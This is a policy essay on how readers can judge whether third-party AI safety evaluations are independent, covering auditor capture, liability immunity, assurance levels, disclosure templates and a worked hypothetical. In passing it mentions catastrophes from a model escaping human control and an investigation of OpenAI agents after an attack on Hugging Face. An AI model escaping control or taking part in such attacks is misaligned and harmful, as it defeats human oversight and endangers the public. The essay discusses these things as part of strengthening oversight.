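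### Capture

Regulatory capture happens when regulated companies gain control of the rules or the people who apply them. AI developers have several opportunities to do this. In Illinois, they choose their auditors. In California, the working groups that advise on IVOs must include engineers from competing AI companies, along with AI safety experts. These engineers know a great deal that the agency needs, but they also have an interest in standards that their employers can easily meet.

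Patrick Sullivan of the compliance firm A-LIGN told Fathom that auditors who depend on paying clients will always seem less impartial. His answer is accreditation, in which another body checks the auditors. Kalkar and colleagues propose a fuller version in which a public body would decide who qualifies as an IVO, an arbitrator would settle disputes over access, and a second IVO would review contested findings. Evaluators would also take proficiency tests like those used in forensic laboratories.

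The second review is the most promising part, because it resembles the backchecks that helped make Gujarat's pollution auditors more honest. None of the three state laws provides for such a review. Connecticut comes closest, since it can withdraw approval, but only after a verified model has caused harm.

### Immunity for auditors

The federal draft of June 2026 would protect IVOs from lawsuits except in cases of wilful misconduct. Suppose an IVO forgets to test a model with its safeguards switched off, and someone later uses the model to help shut down a power grid. The IVO was careless but did nothing wrong on purpose, so the victims could not sue it.

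One practical argument for giving evaluators legal protection is that, as Fathom points out, nobody has settled who is liable when a system passes an evaluation and then causes harm. Evaluators therefore face open-ended risks that insurers don't know how to price, and capable firms may stay out of the market. Rumman Chowdhury, who heads the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, has called legal protection one of the most useful things legislation could provide. Fathom adds that the aim is to clarify obligations, and that firms should still be held responsible for shoddy work.

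The June draft goes well beyond that aim. An evaluator with $10 million in revenue cannot pay for a billion-dollar disaster, so some limit on its liability is reasonable. A cap on damages, combined with compulsory insurance, would keep firms in the market while still making carelessness expensive. It would also give insurers a reason to check an auditor's methods. Near-total immunity would remove one of the few pressures on an evaluator to be strict when its client hopes for a good result.

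### Catastrophic risk alone

Illinois and the two federal bills on IVOs focus on catastrophes. The Illinois definition covers a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in damage, through means such as a weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes human control. It would not cover a recruitment system that wrongly rejected 100,000 disabled applicants. Kalkar and colleagues object that developers have shaped this agenda and that it distracts from more common harms. They cite a draft bill from Anthropic that would allow government action only in response to an imminent catastrophe of similar size.

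Defenders of the narrower focus can reply that only a few companies hold the evidence about catastrophic risks, and that no other regulator is examining it. Laws against discrimination and unsafe products already cover many ordinary harms. Kalkar and colleagues accept that many AI tools don't need an IVO, and that internal testing or existing sector rules are sometimes enough. Two of them work for Chowdhury's company, which evaluates AI products for businesses, so they have an interest in a wider system.

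A wider remit would also make auditors less dependent on frontier developers, because their clients could include the thousands of hospitals, banks and employers that use AI. Connecticut's pilot, which covers injuries, property damage and breaches of privacy, could help this market grow. Auditors that also sold advice to these clients would need a rule like AB 1405's against checking their own work.

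## How a reader decides whether to accept an evaluation as independent

A reader who knows who paid an evaluator, what it could see and who had the final say over its report still has to decide how far to rely on the report. Acceptance criteria are the conditions a reader sets before treating an evaluation as independent evidence. They should depend on what the reader stands to lose. For example, a few unexplained ties are acceptable to someone choosing a chatbot to plan a holiday, but not to a regulator deciding whether a company may release a model that could help build a weapon.

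Suppose, using invented numbers, that one in ten models of a certain kind is dangerous. A strict evaluator passes 95 per cent of the safe models and 20 per cent of the dangerous ones. A lenient evaluator runs the same tests but resolves doubtful results in the developer's favour, and passes 99 per cent of the safe models and 60 per cent of the dangerous ones.

| Evaluator | Chance that a model is dangerous if it passes | Chance that a model is dangerous if it fails |
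|---|---|---|
| Strict | 2.3% | 64% |
| Lenient | 6.3% | 82% |

A buyer willing to accept a 7 per cent risk could rely on a pass from either evaluator, but a regulator that wanted the risk below 3 per cent could rely only on a pass from the strict one. A fail is more convincing from the lenient evaluator, because it fails so few safe models. Independence therefore matters most when a report is reassuring. Real readers don't know these percentages, so they have to judge how lenient an evaluator is likely to be from its ties and working conditions.

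### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage and colleagues, January 2026) proposes the most detailed criteria for AI audits so far. It defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how confident the auditor is in a conclusion. At each higher level, the auditor sees more and relies less on the company's statements.

At AAL-1, the auditor can query several versions of a model, read its written reasoning and switch off some of its filters. The company also supplies a few internal documents and written statements, which the auditor largely accepts without checking. The audit can find dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out and obvious discrepancies between the company's policies and its documents, but it can't detect deliberate concealment.

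An AAL-2 auditor relies mainly on evidence it gathers itself. It sees part of the model's internals, samples of training logs, records of computing use and reports of past incidents, and it interviews staff from several departments. It also reruns some of the company's own tests and checks that the model it examined is the one the public uses. These steps can expose carelessness and cherry-picked results, but a company determined to hide a whole training run could still do so.

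At AAL-3, the auditor may look into any system or decision, has full access to the models and can read internal messages about safety. The auditor also tracks the company's computing power closely enough to notice a major undisclosed training run. Most attempts at concealment would fail, but a company might still succeed by tampering with the monitoring equipment or conspiring with others.

At AAL-4, evaluators assume the company has great resources and is trying to cheat. Several teams work separately and inspect buildings at short notice. They check the chips for tampering, and employees can earn a bounty for revealing hidden computers. These checks are modeled on arms control, and Brundage and colleagues think an agreement between the United States and China on AI safety might need checks of this kind. Even these could miss a completely new method of evasion.

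| Level | Duration | Rough cost | Rules on independence | Feasible when? (January 2026 estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks to a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 | Ordinary disclosure of conflicts | Already |
| AAL-2 | Months | $1 million or more | Cooling-off periods, varied income, disclosed terms | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3 | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Stricter financial disclosure; someone other than the company pays | Possibly early 2027 |
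| AAL-4 | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Probably needs government involvement | Possibly late 2027 |

The dates for the top two levels assumed that heavy investment would begin soon. Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible when they wrote the paper. They wanted AAL-1 to be the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 to be the near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

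They placed the best existing work at AAL-1 because even privileged evaluators got only a few weeks, limited documents and little chance to check what the company told them. Most evaluators had access only to the public product and did not reach AAL-1. Some work since then has gone further. METR's November assessment of Anthropic, which used private data and staff interviews, looks more like AAL-2, although it covered only the speed of research. Apollo's four months at OpenAI would also be long enough for AAL-2, but by Apollo's account its access is much too narrow.

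A high assurance level requires independence, but independence alone isn't enough. A university group that buys ordinary access with its own grant may have no ties to the developer and still fall short of AAL-1, which requires some non-public information. Several years of wide access to Anthropic would suit AAL-3, but Accenture wouldn't qualify because Anthropic pays it, and AAL-3 requires the money to come from elsewhere. The level also doesn't measure how well the company did, since an auditor could conclude with high assurance that its safeguards are terrible.

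Readers can also mistakenly apply an audit's sound conclusion to systems it didn't cover. A developer runs many systems at once, including versions for its own staff and for particular customers, so an audit of the main public model may be correct and still miss a riskier version. The developer may also loosen a filter or connect the model to a new tool a week after the auditors leave. Brundage and colleagues therefore want each audit to name the version and settings it covers, and to lapse when these change materially.

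### Rules about people

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes its strictest rules for the lead auditor, who coordinates an audit and takes responsibility for it. The lead must hold no direct equity in the audited company and must disclose indirect interests, such as shares held through an index fund. The rest of the team need only disclose their shares. Brundage and colleagues also call for cooling-off periods, though they don't specify a length, and for public registers of auditors' affiliations and financial stakes.

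They allow exceptions because so few people have the necessary skills. If a long cooling-off period would exclude too many of them, someone who has just left a developer could join the audit as a subcontractor with a narrow technical task. The auditor would have to justify any exception and disclose it prominently.

This leaves a loophole, which Brundage and colleagues acknowledge. A lead auditor with no shares could act as a front for a subcontractor who owns plenty and does the real work. They reply that this could happen under any conflict-of-interest rules, and suggest that lead auditors sign their findings, which has improved results in financial auditing. A signature gives the lead a reason to check the work, but it doesn't show readers who did what. Readers need to know this because a shareholder who built the software for running the tests had little opportunity to favour the company,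 while one who decided whether three odd answers counted as deception had a good deal more. Auditors should therefore disclose each shareholder's task along with the holding and its approximate value.

Miles Brundage, the proposal's lead author, used to work at OpenAI and co-founded AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes frontier auditing and plans pilot audits. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage names its funders, including Coefficient Giving, the AI Underwriting Company, Fathom, and several current and former non-executive employees of frontier companies. No donor provides most of the money. Five companies, among them Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, have offered free use of their models.

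Unlike Transluce's, this declaration covers former employees. But it gives no amounts, so one donor could be supplying 49 per cent of the budget. It also leaves unclear whether AVERI accepted the companies' offers. Several funders want auditing to spread, which gives AVERI a reason to find that companies need more of it.

### What published reports leave out

A template can prompt evaluators to disclose ties that they would otherwise forget or prefer not to mention. Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, designed one that evaluators can publish separately or fold into an existing report. It asks who the auditors are, what they evaluated and how, what access and resources they had, and who reviewed the work. A section called "integrity" covers the auditors' ties:

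- **Selection:** how the auditors came to be chosen, by what criteria, and whether anyone outside the company took part in the choice.
- **Conflicts of interest:** relationships with the company, earlier payments from it, financial interests in the result, and steps to limit their effect.
- **Pay and contract:** the type of fee, any reward that depends on performance, and any non-disclosure agreement.

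Staufer and colleagues then scored 20 evaluation reports on frontier systems, published between 2023 and early 2025. They gave each report zero, one or two points for how fully it covered a subject. The average was 1.25 for what the evaluators tested, 0.35 for access and resources, and 0.15 for integrity. Seven reports gave some information about access or resources. Three gave some about selection, conflicts or contracts, but mostly for the people hired to provide human scores for comparison. No report stated what would make its findings out of date.

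Outside evaluators did no better at reporting their own ties. All seven reports by METR, Apollo and the government institutes scored zero for integrity, and the only three reports that scored above zero came from developers. Rules and guidelines put little pressure on evaluators to report more. Staufer and colleagues found that, of 21 laws, standards and company policies, eight called for reporting on integrity and two on access and resources.

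The scale is coarse, and practice has improved since, as METR's AEF-1 checklist and Transluce's policy show. When an older report doesn't mention an evaluator's ties, readers should still assume only that nobody asked about them.

STREAM, another reporting standard, is often useful, but not for judging an evaluator's independence. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out 28 criteria for reporting tests of a model's chemical and biological abilities. They cover the threat, the questions and scoring, how evaluators drew out the model's abilities, the model's results, the human scores for comparison, and the interpretation. None of them covers who paid the evaluator or what ties it has. A developer could meet all 28 in a report written entirely by its own staff.

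Good reporting of methods still helps a reader notice selectively presented results. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied STREAM to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 23 criteria counted, eight were fully met by at least one report, another eight were partly met by at least one, and seven were met by none. No report included an example test question, fully described how testers prompted the model, or specified what evidence would disprove its conclusions. The companies had a chance to object to these scores before publication.

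Two of the gaps changed how dangerous a model looked. Google's report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models but not with human experts. When Reed and colleagues added the experts' scores, the model beat them on three of six tests and was plausibly level on the other three, although the experts had taken a harder version of one test. In OpenAI's report, o3 and the older o1 both scored 59 per cent on a virology test with one correct answer per question. SecureBio later ran a harder format of the test, in which the model had to find every correct answer, and o3 scored 44 per cent and o1 scored 35. OpenAI could not have followed SecureBio's recommended method, which came out after OpenAI's report. Neither case is evidence of bad faith, but both show how much an author can influence a reader without stating anything false.

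STREAM also lets a developer withhold details that are too dangerous to publish. The developer loses no marks if it shows them to an independent party, such as a government institute, and prints that party's statement in the report. The reader then has to ask what ties the statement's signer has.

### What journals and conferences do with a declaration

A reader shouldn't assume that peer reviewers considered a paper's competing interests, even where publishing rules require authors to disclose them. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, requires authors to declare their funding and any related financial interests, but its template tells them to leave that declaration out of the anonymous version that reviewers read. Anonymity stops reviewers from favouring famous laboratories, but it also prevents them from knowing whether a developer funded the work behind a safety claim.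 When such conferences ask about conflicts during review, they mostly mean ties between reviewers and authors, such as a recent joint paper.

*Nature* and its sister journals ask authors about financial and non-financial interests and publish the answers with the article. Authors whose confidentiality agreements forbid disclosure must state that such an agreement exists, and the journals provide wording for this. Such a statement in the first version of the FrontierMath paper would have warned readers that Epoch had a tie it couldn't discuss.

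Editors and reviewers who do see a declaration rarely reject a paper because of it. They can ask for the data, ask someone without the tie to repeat the analysis, or make the authors claim less. The last of these suits AI safety, where much of the evidence is secret. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, complain that the most consequential claims in the field are often the hardest to reproduce. They propose that authors list every safety claim in a paper, and that the conference limit each claim according to who can check it:

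| Who can check the evidence | What the authors may claim |
|---|---|
| Anyone | Whatever the evidence supports |
| A confidential panel or approved independent auditors | A strong but qualified conclusion |
| Nobody outside the company | Background only; it cannot show that a model is safe enough to release |

Vishwarupe and colleagues designed this scheme for secrecy, but it would also work for conflicts of interest. A tie to the developer need not disqualify a paper if its authors claim only what someone without the tie has confirmed.

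### The questions in order

A reader can combine these ideas into a test with four outcomes. A reader who *accepts* a report relies on its conclusion as written. One who *accepts it with stated limits* relies on a narrower conclusion and repeats the limits whenever citing it. One who *treats it as developer evidence* gives it the same weight as the developer's own system card, even if the report names an outside author. One who *rejects* it gives it no weight.

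1. **What decision depends on the report, and how bad would a mistake be?** The answer determines how strict to be with the rest.
2. **Has the evaluator declared who chose and paid it, what ties its team has and who controlled the text?** If not, the reader should ask. If the evaluator won't answer or its contract forbids it to, treat the report as developer evidence.
3. **Do public records contradict the declaration?** Reject the report if the evaluator lied about something important. If it made an honest omission, add the missing tie and carry on.
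4. **Did pay depend on the findings, or could the developer change them?** Either normally makes the report developer evidence. If the evaluator discloses that the developer had such a power and did not use it, accept with limits.
5. **Did anyone with a significant stake lead the work or make its judgement calls?** Treat the report as developer evidence unless someone without a stake has reviewed those calls.
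6. **Could the evaluator see enough to support its conclusion?** If not, cut the conclusion down to what it did see. If nothing is left, reject it.
7. **Did redactions remove important evidence?** Accept with limits, and look for a second evaluator who has seen the evidence.
8. **Has the system changed since the test?** The conclusion applies only to the version tested.

A reader can accept a finding that hurts the developer even if the answers to questions 4 and 5 are poor, unless the evaluator has a stake in a competitor or a strong prior belief that AI is dangerous.

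METR's October review of Anthropic's report on misalignment would pass with limits at question 4, because Anthropic could have vetoed it and METR disclosed this. Question 6 matters more for METR's investigation of OpenAI's agents after the attack on Hugging Face. Charnock and colleagues report that METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. The investigators could not question the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data, and they had to rely on often unreliable AI agents for much of the analysis. A reader can rely on what they found but should be cautious about concluding that something did not happen because they found no evidence of it.

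Financial auditors already have a similar range of outcomes. If a company withholds evidence, its auditor can give a qualified opinion, which excludes the part the auditor could not check, or decline to give an opinion. Brundage and colleagues want AI auditors to follow this practice and to draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without a good reason.

### One declaration, three readers

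Suppose that an invented firm, Pellow Testing, publishes this declaration with its report:

> From 1 September to 3 October, we tested Model K's ability to carry out cyberattacks. The developer chose us and paid a fixed fee of $450,000, about 9 per cent of our yearly income. We wrote the tests. We had access to a version without safeguards throughout, and to the release version for the last four days. Our lead evaluator owns no shares in AI companies. One of the other six evaluators worked for the developer until ten months ago and still owns some of its shares. The developer requested three redactions. We agreed to two, and neither affects our conclusion that Model K cannot break into a well-defended network without expert help.

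This is better than most real declarations, but it omits the size of the shareholding, what the shareholder did, and whether there were job talks or other business with the developer. A bank that wants to use Model K writes to ask, and Pellow replies that there were no job talks or other business. The shares are worth about $600,000, and their owner decided which of 31 ambiguous attempts counted as successful break-ins.

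A student writing an essay on AI and crime can accept the report as it stands, because a mistake would do little harm and the evaluator has disclosed its main ties.

The bank has more at stake and the report fails question 5, so the bank asks Pellow to have someone without shares rescore the 31 attempts without seeing the first scores. If the second scorer changes two of them and the conclusion stands, the bank can accept the report, but only as a finding about the model's underlying ability, because Pellow had the release version for only four days. The bank should find out separately how well the safeguards work. If the second scorer changes 14, the bank should treat the original report as developer evidence.

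A regulator deciding whether the developer may release Model K should treat the report as evidence from the developer, even if the new scores agree. The developer chose Pellow, and Pellow may hope for another contract. The regulator could appoint a second evaluator to repeat a sample of the tests on the release version. If the results match, the regulator can rely on the repeated tests.

Changing one fact can change whether readers should accept the report. If Pellow had stated that nobody on the team owned shares, and the bank had found that someone did, all three readers should reject the report. If Pellow had instead found that Model K *could* break into the network, the shares would hardly matter, since their owner would have lost money by reporting it.

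### Box-ticking and scarce experts

Any list of questions gives evaluators a reason to aim for the right answers. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge this risk, citing Goodhart's law, which holds that people given a measure as a target will pursue the measure and neglect its purpose. An evaluator could move a shareholder from the lead role to another role on the team and give the right answer to every question without changing who makes the decisions.

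Precise questions are harder to answer with empty statements. McCaslin and colleagues preferred to ask about the question-writers' experience and whether anyone had independently reviewed the answer key. They rejected vaguer prompts, such as whether a report describes how a test was developed, because one bland sentence could satisfy them. For the same reason, "Who scored the ambiguous results, and what do they own?" is a better question than "Did you manage conflicts of interest?"

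Readers can also avoid adding up the answers, because seven good answers out of eight are worth little if the eighth reveals that the company rewrote the conclusion. Some checks don't depend on the form. Brundage and colleagues suggest that an oversight body could give a second auditor the same access and have it repeat an audit. This could expose a lenient evaluator, however carefully it had filled in the form.

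Filling in a longer form takes time that evaluators with a few weeks of access may need for testing. Staufer and colleagues concede that thorough reporting could be hard for small organisations. Most facts about ownership, income and staff change slowly, so an evaluator can publish them once, update them when they change, and add only what is specific to each evaluation.

The more serious worry is that strict rules would exclude the only people able to do the work. Someone who spent five years building a developer's monitoring software may spot a flaw in it faster than any outsider, but may also own many of the developer's shares. If readers could only accept or reject an evaluation, they would have to either give up that person's knowledge or lower their standards. With four possible outcomes, the expert can look for flaws and someone without shares can interpret the results.

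There are also more potential evaluators without ties to AI developers than there seem to be. Brundage and colleagues point to graduate students and academics who have many of the technical skills and need training mainly in how to audit. Cybersecurity already has plenty of professional testers. Independent evaluators are harder to find for biological weapons, because few people know enough, and laws and secrecy restrict what they can share.

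Sometimes no evaluator who is both competent and independent will be available before a decision is due. The reader should then use the best available evaluation and label it as developer evidence. If a regulator instead relaxes its definition of independence to fit whoever is available, it will find the definition hard to tighten again when better evaluators appear.
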